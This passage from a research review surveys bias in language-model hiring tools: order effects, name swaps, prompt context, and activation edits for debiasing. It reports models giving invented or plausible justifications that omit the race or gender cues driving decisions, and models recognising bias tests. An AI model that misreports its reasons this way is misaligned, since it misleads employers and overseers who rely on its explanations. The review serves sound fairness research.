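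The preference for women almost vanished when the models scored one CV at a time from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.09 standard deviations higher overall, and no single model showed a significant difference. Language models had written all the CVs from similar prompts, so the candidates were close in quality. A model that has to choose between near-equals may rely on other differences, including gender and the order of the CVs. Rozado argues that this kind of choice resembles the final stage of real hiring, when employers compare a few similar candidates.

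### Position effects in other experiments

The callback audit by Gao and colleagues avoided position effects by showing each model one candidate at a time. Experiments that compare candidates have repeatedly found position effects, but not always in the same direction. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports strong order effects in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's probability of choosing a candidate was often near 0 or 1, even though the prompts were meant to produce an even split.

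Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found the opposite of Rozado's pattern in four open-weight models, which all chose the stronger of two résumés significantly more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues infer that the weaker résumé then won more often, but this doesn't follow, because the models could also declare a tie. When the models picked one of four résumés, they were most likely to choose the strongest when it came last. An employer therefore can't assume that a given model favours the top of the list.

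*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of preferences in language models, proposes a more charitable interpretation of order effects, in which a model with no preference between two options may express this by always choosing the one in a particular position. Averaging the answers over both orders turns this pattern into an even split, and the averaged answers predicted the models' other choices better. On this view, a position effect shows that the model has no preference between the candidates and no way to report a tie.

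In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. In one task, the models ranked four applications and could give several the same rank. When the applications were identical except for names suggesting different races, the models ranked them all equal every time. They did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't show special care about race. The ties may not show how the models behave in ordinary use either, because when asked what the request was for, the models described 89% of the race comparisons as fairness or bias tests.

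To get an informative ranking, Vohra and Ravikiran used applications of different quality and balanced race across quality levels and positions. The models described only 2% of these comparisons as fairness tests. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, about twice the largest effect of race or gender in the rankings, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Recent models therefore still show position effects, but this one is small.

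### Edits that have nothing to do with identity

Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best*, tested two stages of a hiring system, using embeddings to rank résumés against a job advertisement and summarising résumés. They report that the summaries differed by race nearly 10% of the time and by gender 1% of the time.

These figures are shares of statistical tests, although the paper's abstract describes them as shares of summaries. Each test compared the summaries for two groups on one property, such as reading ease or positive tone, and nearly 10% of the tests for race found a significant difference. A revised version, *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025), doubled the number of summarising models to six and reports up to 20% for race and 3% for gender. It also used a less strict correction for multiple tests, which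 may explain part of the increase. Its discussion suggests that in the worst case 20% of the remaining candidates would be described less favourably, but a share of significant tests can't support that estimate.

For the rankings, the researchers took the top résumés for each job, replaced the first name with one from another racial or gender group, and counted how many résumés dropped out of the top. With a shortlist of five, 46% dropped out on average across four embedding models. Résumés dropped out at a similar rate in a comparison test, where the new name came from the same group and was about as common as the original. If a résumé loses its place when Emily becomes Lakisha, but would also have lost it when Emily became Claire, race doesn't explain the loss.

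Typing errors and lost line breaks also changed how résumés ranked, though usually less than names did. The exception was Mistral's embedding model, where 73% of the top five dropped out when the researchers replaced line breaks with spaces. Some turnover is inevitable, because a résumé may rank near the top partly because of details that happened to suit the model.

The direction of the name change still mattered. Mistral's model dropped 63% of its top-five résumés when male names became female, but only 28% when female names became male. General sensitivity to names can't explain that difference. However, the other three models were more likely to drop a résumé when a female name became male. For race, the same three models were more sensitive to a change from a White name to a Black one, while Mistral's model was more sensitive to the reverse. A company could therefore change which groups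 it disadvantages by switching model suppliers.

### Recognising the better candidate

If a model can't judge qualifications, irrelevant details are more likely to decide the outcome. To test how well a model judges them, researchers need pairs of candidates in which one is known to be better, but real hiring records rarely show which one is. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore built their own pairs in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*.

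The researchers extracted the required and preferred qualifications from 186 real job descriptions. For each job, a language model wrote a résumé that met exactly the requirements. They then made a weaker version by removing one, two or three required qualifications, or a stronger one by adding preferred qualifications. The better candidate in each pair therefore had all the other's qualifications and more that the employer wanted. To make equal pairs, they reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications and added different signs of race and gender.

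The models could choose either candidate or decline to choose. When the candidates differed by one qualification, the share of correct choices ranged from 44% for Llama 3.3 70B to 93% for Claude Sonnet 4, depending partly on which model had written the résumés. GPT-5 scored 83% or 90%. When the candidates differed by three qualifications, most models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Their errors were mostly refusals to choose, and the median model picked the weaker candidate in only 7% of its errors.

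The table shows results for software engineering jobs. The middle column comes from a check on real résumés posted on Reddit, which were harder for most of the models.

| Model | Chose the better candidate | Chose the better candidate, real résumés | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 66% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 43% | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 70% | 72% |
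| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89% | 90% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 90% | 83% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 90% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 81% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 92% | 95% |

A model needs to do well both on pairs of equal candidates and on pairs where one candidate is better. Llama 3.3 70B recognised nearly all the equal pairs, but it also declined to choose in many cases where one candidate was better. Gemma 3 12B usually found the better candidate but chose between equal candidates most of the time, and such choices can only rest on something irrelevant. Some models justified these choices with invented reasons, such as "better formatting" when the résumés were formatted similarly.

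The models treated groups differently mainly when the candidates were equally qualified. When the résumés stated race or gender openly, for instance with an award from a professional association for Black or White people, the models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of equally qualified pairs and members of the other groups in 24% on average. When the models had to choose one candidate, they picked White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference. When one candidate was better, the models wrongly favoured members of every group at similar rates.

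A preference matters most between equal candidates. Suppose a female name multiplies the odds of selection by 1.32, the ratio in Rozado's overall results. Between two equal candidates, the woman's chance rises from 50% to 57%. If the man is clearly stronger and would otherwise win 95% of the time, her chance rises only from 5% to 6.5%. A model that does not detect the man's stronger record rates the two as nearly equal, so the same preference raises her chance by about 7 points instead of 1.5.

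### How the form of the answer changes the result

Roy and colleagues used the same method to build 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, with variants that lacked required qualifications or had extra preferred ones. Fifteen experts compared some of the pairs and agreed with the intended order in about 80% of their judgements. The researchers then asked the four models for six kinds of judgement, including a yes-or-no decision to shortlist, a score from 0 to 100 and a ranking.

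The models' scores reflected missing qualifications far better than their yes-or-no shortlisting decisions did. When a résumé lost three required qualifications, every model lowered its average score for at least 13 of the 14 jobs. Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted the weakened résumé less often for only two jobs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so for twelve. MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score for a software engineer from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the candidate every time.

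An audit based on yes-or-no decisions could miss a name effect for the same reason. Roy and colleagues compared scores for US first names associated with five racial and ethnic groups. They found no significant differences in three of the models but 29 in Nemotron, whose decisions responded least to missing qualifications. For one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic male names and 85 with South Asian female names.

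The researchers found no overall effect of Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes, though some individual results look alarming. GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same weakened résumé, and only the first surname belongs to the disadvantaged category. But chance alone will produce some large gaps among thousands of scores, and the researchers picked out such examples after seeing the results. Other examples went the other way.

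### The wording of the advertisement

The text of a job advertisement can affect the gap even when the candidates and the instructions stay the same. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* tested this by having the six models that played job seekers also act as recruiters and rate how well a job suited a candidate. The models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The candidates' profiles stated gender or race outright and were otherwise identical.

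For gender, 20 advertisements used "agentic" words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 20 used "communal" words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". For race, the advertisements in each of 20 pairs shared a job title, but one emphasised equal opportunity and the other used phrases associated with exclusive workplaces, such as "seamless cultural fit". In the table, a positive gap favours the male or White candidate.

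| Language of the advertisement | Male or White candidate | Female or Black candidate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic (gender) | 6.85 | 6.72 | +0.13 |
| Communal (gender) | 7.11 | 7.53 | −0.42 |
| Exclusionary (race) | 6.16 | 6.25 | −0.09 |
| Inclusive (race) | 7.16 | 8.45 | −1.29 |

The study concludes that agentic language penalises women, because women's scores differed significantly between the two kinds of advertisement while men's did not. That comparison doesn't test for a gender effect, which would require women's scores to have changed more than men's. The averages suggest that they did, by 0.55 points. The advertisements also described different jobs, such as sales strategist and patient care coordinator, so the models may have responded partly to the occupation. The difference in scores remained when the researchers hid the job titles, but the descriptions still revealed the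 type of work.

The race experiment is easier to interpret because the job titles matched. The study describes its result as a penalty on non-White candidates, whose scores fell furthest under exclusionary language. Yet White candidates had the lowest average score under both kinds of language, and exclusionary wording removed most, but not all, of Black candidates' advantage over them. Some of that advantage may also have arisen because the inclusive advertisements welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, which the model may have treated as a hiring criterion.

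Changing the instructions rather than the advertisement had little effect in two other experiments. Castleman and colleagues found similar results with three sets of prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran found that one rewording seemed to lower Black candidates' ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications more often. When they compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points. The gap produced by this flaw was larger than any racial difference they found in hiring ratings.

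### What a name signals besides race

Even in a well-balanced experiment, a name rarely signals only one trait. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that names can mix ancestry and class with broader cultural cues. Seshadri and colleagues add age and region. "Doris" and "Madison", for example, may suggest women born decades apart. If a study compares a set of White names with a set of Black names that also sound younger or poorer, the measured gap reflects those differences as well as race.

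*AgentFairBench* (2026), the benchmark that supplied Vohra and Ravikiran's applications, checked what four models infer from names. The models identified the intended race every time. One model also judged 93% of the Black names to be of lower social status, while a Qwen model judged none to be. No model assigned lower status to a White name. So for some models, swapping names changes both perceived race and perceived class. The check used names alone, and a résumé with a degree and a steady career might change the impression of class.

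Researchers have partly addressed the risk that the choice of names distorts the results. Seshadri and colleagues matched names by how often they appear in a large text collection, which reduces the effect of familiarity. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 names and repeated the analysis leaving out one name at a time, and no single name changed the results much. Neither step separates race from class, because the Black names as a whole may still suggest lower status. *AgentFairBench* points out that separating them would require a different experiment, using names that are associated with different races but that people or models perceive as equal in status.

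Stating the group outright avoids the ambiguity, but few applicants do so, and it may reveal that the résumé is part of a bias test. Awards and memberships are more realistic but can also count as qualifications. When Seshadri and colleagues added clubs, awards and volunteering to the names, the share of résumés displaced by changing a White candidate to a Black one was 16.4 percentage points higher than when only the name changed. For the reverse change, the difference was only 2.9 points. The added text may have made some résumés less similar to the job advertisement for reasons other than race.

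If a model rejects an applicant named Lakisha because her name suggests poverty, she has still lost the job because of her name, and other Black applicants are likely to suffer too. But a developer who wants to correct the model needs to know whether it responds to race, class or an unfamiliar word.

### Brittleness or bias

Seshadri and colleagues suggest that unfair results may stem partly from general brittleness, where small changes of any kind can alter a model's output. Their same-group name swaps are the best evidence for this, and the different scores that Hoffstedde and colleagues got for identical applications also support it. If much of the variation in a model's decisions occurs even when the group stays the same, counting every changed decision as discrimination greatly exaggerates the bias.

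Brittleness alone, however, would not be expected to favour the same group each time. Rozado's models favoured women in all 70 professions, although the result for carpenters wasn't significant. The 22 models' results aren't independent, because developers train on overlapping text and all the models were given similar CVs. Even so, random instability would have brought the women's share close to 50%.

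In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), models also judged anonymised résumés with subtle cultural markers. Résumés with Chinese or Caucasian markers tended to rank highest and those with Indian or Malay markers lowest, both in direct comparisons and when models scored candidates for a shortlist. The order was similar across models, and noise wouldn't produce the same order repeatedly, though the markers may carry information about class as well as ethnicity.

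The evidence of a consistent preference is weaker for recent models. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons by race and gender before collecting data, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the racial callback gap was 0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. Black candidates' ratings were 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, which hints at a small preference in the same direction as many earlier studies found.

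Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps in the triage data to check that their rankings could reveal bias. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but couldn't distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. Their method would therefore have detected large biases but could have missed small ones. The prompts were also minimal, whereas Keita and colleagues cite work in which realistic company context produced gaps of up to 12 points.

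Brittleness explains the embedding rankings better than it explains Rozado's forced choices. In the rankings, swaps within a group did about as much damage as swaps between groups, and the favoured group varied by model. Brittleness and demographic preference also need different remedies. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the answers would cancel the advantage of being listed first, but the models Rozado tested would still choose the woman 57% of the time.

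## Realistic hiring context, stated reasons and edits inside the model

Many of the experiments described so far used short prompts, whereas a real employer's prompt may include the company's name, a description of its culture and the small number of applicants it can interview. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added such details to prompts that included instructions not to discriminate. Callback gaps of up to 12 points appeared, in favour of Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks then largely removed the gaps by editing the models' internal calculations.

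### Instructions not to discriminate

The simplest remedy for bias is an instruction, which an employer can add to any model's prompt, and early results were encouraging. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, a visa or a job offer. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. The researchers created a version of each question for every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, then measured the probability that Anthropic's Claude 2.0 would answer "yes".

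Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-White people, and disfavoured people over 60. This is further evidence against the idea that models from 2023 generally favoured White men. The differences by race were much smaller when only a name signalled the group. Most of the differences disappeared when the prompt stated that discrimination was illegal, or asked the model to think about how to avoid it before answering. Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023) also found instructions sufficient in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, which used real résumés with changed names, according to Karvonen and Marks.

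Later experiments were less encouraging. The fairness sentence that Gerszberg and colleagues tried on GPT-3.5 even widened its gender gap in hiring.

### Adding the employer to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks used up to 120 real résumés from information technology workers, with names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to an interview. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias:

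- a reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a warning from Tamkin and colleagues' study, which ruled out discrimination both for and against disadvantaged groups
- a request to check the assessment for hidden assumptions
- a long statement about fairness in hiring

With these instructions and no further context, the average racial gap was under 2 points in all seven models. The researchers then told the models that the job was at Meta and added the description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table averages the published results over the four instructions. A negative gap means the model favoured Black or female candidates.

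| Model | Accepted, simple prompt | Race gap, simple prompt | Accepted, Meta's text | Race gap, Meta's text | Gender gap, Meta's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | −1.9 | 40% | −11.6 | −6.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86% | +0.7 | 53% | −10.3 | −2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | −1.1 | 68% | −8.9 | −4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | −0.5 | 49% | −8.4 | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | −1.1 | 59% | −6.6 | −6.1 |
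| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | −0.5 | 83% | −3.8 | −2.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95% | −0.5 | 80% | −2.1 | −0.3 |

With Meta's text, Mistral accepted 34% of White candidates and 46% of Black candidates, an impact ratio of 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The simple prompt had also left a gap, with GPT-4o accepting women 3.8 percentage points more often than men.

The added text also made every model stricter, which allowed a larger gap, but strictness can't be the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 82% of candidates both with one instruction in the simple prompt and with a different instruction and Meta's text. The racial gap in favour of Black candidates was 1.4 points in the first case and 7.5 in the second.

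No instruction worked best for every model. Mistral's racial gap was 4.1 points with Tamkin and colleagues' wording, compared with 13 to 15 points with the other three instructions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same wording left a gap of 10.8 points, twice the gap left by the request to check for hidden assumptions. All the published results come from prompts with one of these instructions, so the instructions failed to prevent the gaps but may have reduced them. Hoffstedde and colleagues' Japanese experiment tested prompts with and without an instruction, and the instruction made little difference.

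In another version, the models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, and the gaps shrank. Karvonen and Marks conclude that reasoning removed the measurable racial bias, but in their figures GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates under all four instructions, by an average of 3.8 points. Karvonen and Marks then told the models that the company could interview only 10 of more than 200 applicants and wanted people in roughly the top 10%. The average racial gap rose from 2.7 to 7.7 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 0.2 to 7.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 3.8 to 4.6 for GPT-4o. With these limits, GPT-4o accepted 16% of men and 24% of women, an impact ratio of 0.67.

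Even these prompts included few details about the job. According to a reply under *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought*, a blog post about the experiment, this was because the résumés varied so widely in skills and experience that most candidates would have been a poor match for any specific job. Real advertisements list requirements, and a model that can check résumés against them may rely less on other cues.

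### Why the gaps favour Black and female candidates

Meta's careers page mentions "people from all backgrounds", which a model could interpret as a hiring preference. Karvonen and Marks therefore deleted the text about diversity, but GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still favoured Black and female candidates by about as much as before. The bias was in the same direction for jobs at General Motors and Palantir. Those two results are weaker evidence, because General Motors tells staff to "be inclusive" in its text and Palantir asks for people from a wide range of backgrounds in its own.

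One commenter on the blog post suggested that a model imitates the screening it expects at a particular company. The reply was that this is plausible, but that the "top 10%" rule often widened the gap too, which the suggestion doesn't obviously explain. Other commenters blamed developers' fear of bad publicity, or the political views of the educated people whose writing models learn from. The experiment didn't test any of these explanations.

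Karvonen and Marks also tested whether the models showed bias without names. They removed names and contact details and added one line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to signal Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory, in the same two cities, to signal White ones. All four open-weight models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the gap was 7.6 points for Mistral and Gemma 3 12B.

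The colleges may also differ in prestige and in the subjects they are known for, so the gap doesn't prove that the models inferred race. But a model may still infer race when names are removed, as the rankings of anonymised résumés in *Small Changes, Big Impact* also suggest.

### Explanations that leave out race and gender

Karvonen and Marks checked more than 1,000 model explanations of hiring decisions, using keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o, and found none that mentioned race or gender. An employer might therefore fail to detect bias by reading a model's explanations.

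The researchers looked most closely at Claude Sonnet 4, which can reason at length before it answers. In a setting where it accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, its decisions on 63 résumés changed with the identity cue. The model did not acknowledge the cue's influence in any of its explanations for those decisions.

In one example, the same résumé, from a network specialist with a military background and about 20 years of experience, was judged under two names. Under the name Tamika Williams, the candidate got an interview, with the explanation that the experience, engineering degree and leadership outweighed "some format issues". Under the name Todd Baker, the candidate was rejected, partly for an "outdated resume format" and for having worked mainly in government. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, so the inconsistency is visible only when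 the two are compared.

The figure of 63 probably overstates how many decisions depended on race or gender. It is more than half of the résumés in the experiment, but the overall gap was only 10 to 11 points. Many of the changes may have been random or have favoured the White or male version. A truthful explanation of a random change wouldn't need to mention race. But chance can't easily explain the overall gap, so at least some explanations left out something that affected the decision.

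Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model's written reasoning is more likely to reflect how it reached its answer in tasks like solving hard mathematics problems than in tasks like judging résumés. A model can't solve a hard problem without working through the steps, but it can judge a résumé almost immediately and then write a plausible justification.

An experiment in which the cause of the model's decisions was known supports this concern. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues used rewards to train a small model to follow simple biases in loan decisions, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to base its decisions entirely on the chosen attribute but rarely gave it as a reason.

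### Searching for factors that models don't mention

Karvonen and Marks had to choose in advance which cues to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated that choice in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). They applied their method to seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. The hiring test reused Karvonen and Marks's résumé data, with 1,336 combinations of résumé and job description.

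The method first sorts the résumés into ten groups by comparing their embeddings. OpenAI's o3 then reads three résumés from each group and proposes factors that might influence a decision. It doesn't see the tested model's answers. A second model writes two versions of each résumé for every factor, such as one that mentions fluent Spanish and one that doesn't. A third model rejects a factor if its two versions also differ in other ways. For hiring, o3 proposed 260 factors, and 90 remained after this check and the removal of duplicates.

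The tested model gives its reasoning and a decision for both versions, starting with about 200 résumés. For the factors that still look promising, the number of résumés doubles at each stage. To count as an unmentioned bias, a factor has to meet two conditions:

- The discordant pairs favour one version significantly more often, according to McNemar's test with a strict correction for the number of factors.
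- The model cites the factor as a reason in no more than 30% of its answers for those pairs. Merely repeating that a candidate speaks Spanish doesn't count as citing it.

The table shows the hiring results in percentage points. Negative numbers again indicate a bias towards female or Black candidates. Ranges cover different ways of signalling the same group, such as a first name or a pronoun. A dash means the method reported no unmentioned bias.

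| Model | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | −3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.9 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | −2.8 to −3.0 | −2.8 to −3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | −2.7 to −3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | −3.1 to −3.7 | −3.5 to −5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −2.8 to −5.1 | −3.0 to −3.7 |

The method drops any factor that the model openly cites, so a dash doesn't mean that the model treated the groups equally. This matters most for Grok 4.1 Fast, which mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. One of Grok's remarks was "likely underrepresented minority based on name". It sometimes counted a minority background in an applicant's favour in admissions, but in loan decisions it noted the applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The automatic check sometimes mistook such remarks for reasons, so Grok's short list of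 biases reflects its open mention of these factors more than equal treatment of the groups.

Across the three tasks and the six other models, all 22 unmentioned gender biases favoured women and all 21 racial or ethnic ones favoured minorities. The method also found factors that nobody had specified in advance. For example, QwQ-32B accepted candidates 4.0 points more often when they spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. In a small follow-up with four other models, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had almost no effect. This suggests the models may have responded partly to ethnicity, but none of the follow-up results remained significant after the strict correction.

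The models' answers did mention many of the factors with the largest effects. In one example, living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points, and every answer discussed it. In another test, better English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and 79% of answers cited it. So written reasoning can reveal a good deal about a decision, even though it often leaves out race and gender.

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to follow 20 biases in loan decisions, each in both directions. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases. When the instructions told the model to state its bias openly, the method correctly excluded all 40. The method can still miss a factor that o3 doesn't propose.

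### Why the newer effects are smaller

Arcuschin and colleagues found hiring effects of mostly 3 to 5 points, and they give Karvonen and Marks's as 6 to 12. They point out that their models reasoned before deciding, which had also reduced the gaps in the earlier experiment. The newer effects aren't small compared with those in Karvonen and Marks's closest condition, which had reasoning and Meta's text but no "top 10%" rule. The average racial gaps there were between 0.2 and 3.8 points.

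The method also excludes biases that the models mention, which Arcuschin and colleagues argue tend to be larger. They call their figures lower bounds because strict statistical thresholds suppress borderline results. This is true of the number of biases they found but not of their size, which may be slightly overestimated because a strict threshold removes weak effects and keeps those that chance has made look strong.

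Training a model to reason didn't make it more likely to mention these biases. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct are built on the same base model, but developers trained only QwQ to reason at length. In loan decisions, each had three unmentioned biases. Of the factors with a significant effect, QwQ cited 97.0% and Qwen2.5 cited 97.2%.

### Moving activations to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks's edit removes a signal of race and gender from the model's calculations, so it doesn't rely on the model following an instruction. As a model processes a prompt, each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Like an embedding, an activation can be pictured as a point in space, and many concepts correspond to a direction in that space. For example, activations for texts about women may on average lie further along a certain direction than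 those for texts about men.

Karvonen and Marks found these directions using the decision questions from Tamkin and colleagues' study. For race, they did the following in each layer, and then repeated the steps for gender:

1. They averaged the activations for texts about White people, and separately for texts about Black people.
2. They subtracted one average from the other. They divided each entry of the result by its standard deviation, so that a few unusually variable entries wouldn't dominate, and scaled the whole list to length 1. The result is the direction u.
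3. They calculated how far each group's average lay along u, and took the midpoint between the two positions, b.
4. While the model screened a résumé, they moved every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − [(v · u) − b] u

Here v · u is the activation's position along the direction. If the two groups' averages lie at 1 and 3, the midpoint is 2. The edit moves an activation at 2.8 to 2 by subtracting 0.8 times u, and it moves an activation at 1.3 up to 2 as well. It leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged, so most of the information about the candidate's experience should survive.

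A simpler edit would move every activation to 0. In the example, 0 does not lie between the two averages, so this would give the model activations unlike its usual ones. The edit worked for Gemma 2 and Mistral but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

### What the edit achieves and what it costs

The table shows the racial gap before and after the edit, averaged over the four instructions. The last column gives the percentage-point change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

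| Model | Meta's text, before | Meta's text, after | Colleges, before | Colleges, after | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −11.6 | +0.6 | −7.6 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −10.3 | −0.2 | −7.6 | +2.1 | −3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −3.8 | −0.5 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −2.1 | +0.5 | −2.3 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit was derived from different texts that didn't use colleges to signal race, yet it reduced the gap between the colleges in all four models. This is the best evidence that the models had treated the colleges partly as a sign of race. Karvonen and Marks also cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025), in which removing racial information from two small models cut bias by only about half and worked poorly when the prompts changed.

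The limit of 2.5 points applies to averages over the four instructions, where gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. After the edit, Gemma 3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points with one instruction and men by 3.2 points with another, which helped bring its average down to 0.7. With about 220 candidates of each gender per instruction, some of that variation is probably chance. An employer would still use only one prompt and would have to test it.

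The edit also changed how strict some models were. With Meta's text, Gemma 3 12B had accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates, but after the edit it accepted about 67% of both. Mistral became stricter, going from 34% of White and 46% of Black candidates to about 33% of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias, but correcting bias alone should have left acceptance between the two original rates. An employer that adopted the edit would therefore need to check that the model still selected the right number of people and still recognised strong candidates, an ability MMLU doesn't measure.

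Only someone with access to a model's weights, the internal numbers set during training, can make the edit. Developers of closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini could do it, but their customers can't. The experiment covered only two racial groups and two genders, and the edited models date from 2024 and 2025. Karvonen and Marks also didn't compare the edit with further training. A reply under their blog post says this would be worth testing, but that the data used to find the directions might not work for training, because the models already show no bias on it.

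Customers of closed models can at least remove candidates' names. Hoffstedde and colleagues used OpenAI's Privacy Filter to replace every name with a marker for private information, which eliminated the gender gap in four models. Their fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the requests that contained the marker.

### Later work on edits

Researchers have since tested related edits on other tasks, but these studies aren't replications of Karvonen and Marks's hiring results. One open question is whether an edit removes information about a group or only stops the model from using it in the usual way. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tested this in Llama 2 7B by training new classifiers to read gender from the model's activations. Before any edit, the classifiers identified the original gender 78.1% of the time. Two common edits, which push activations from one gender towards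 the other, changed the model's choice of words as intended in most cases, but the classifiers then identified the original gender 93.8% and 99.3% of the time.

The method proposed in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) lowered this to 63.3%, but it also lowered the classifiers' accuracy for profession from 56.2% to 49.5%. Losing some of the information about people's professions could matter in hiring. These figures don't apply directly to Karvonen and Marks's edit, which moves both genders to the same point, but they show that a successful change in a model's output doesn't prove the information has gone.

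*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) addresses the restriction to a few labelled groups by using people's written profiles instead of group labels. In a test on Stack Overflow data with Llama 3.1 8B, the most effective variant reduced a performance gap linked to users' display names from 4.5 to 1.5 points, while the score on the main task fell from 69.7 to 68.0.

Edits can also reveal a bias that doesn't appear in a model's decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes such a test for credit decisions. The test adds the average difference between two groups' activations to the activations for individual applicants and counts how many decisions change. If pushing the activations in one direction changes more decisions than pushing them in the other, the model is biased even if its approval rates are equal. A company could run this test before a new prompt or a stricter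 hiring rule brings the bias out.

Such methods may not be common in hiring systems yet. According to *Fairness Pruning* (2026), editing activations is still less widely used than older ways of reducing bias.

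## Bias brought in by retrieved knowledge and stereotype graphs

Editing a model's activations doesn't remove stereotypes from the documents it reads. In a RAG system, those documents may be company guidelines, web pages or old interview notes, and they can contain stereotypes even if nobody has tampered with them. Researchers have studied their influence mostly with question benchmarks such as BBQ, in which the right answer to an ambiguous question is that there isn't enough information to tell. The results show how documents change a model's answers about people, but not how they change hiring decisions.

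### Collections with a known share of biased text

In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) gave document collections to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models, varying the share of biased documents from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. For one task, they turned most of their BBQ questions into documents and kept the rest for testing. A fair document contained a question with enough information to answer it, along with the correct answer. A biased document contained an ambiguous question and a stereotyped answer. In another task, the models predicted whether pupils had high or low reading scores, and the biased documents gave every girl a high score and every boy a low one.

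Bias generally rose with the share of biased documents, and a 20% share was enough to produce biased answers. On BBQ, the GPT models' bias increased more for religion and age than for race. The Llama models looked fairer than the GPT models, but they refused more often, and Hu and colleagues counted refusals as unbiased. The Llama models also answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, and the researchers suspect that these models were partly guessing.

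Filtering out the best-known biases didn't always protect the groups concerned. GPT-4o became more biased about race when the documents about race were fair but those about nationality, sexual orientation or gender identity were biased. GPT-4o-mini didn't show the same links. Biased documents on other topics sometimes reduced bias about physical appearance and socioeconomic status. These results are weak evidence for any particular link between categories, but they suggest that filtering for race and gender alone may not be enough.

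Surprisingly, even collections with no biased documents increased bias in many categories, including age and gender for the GPT models. Hu and colleagues attribute this to retrieved text making a model more confident, so that it names a person where it would otherwise have answered "I do not know".

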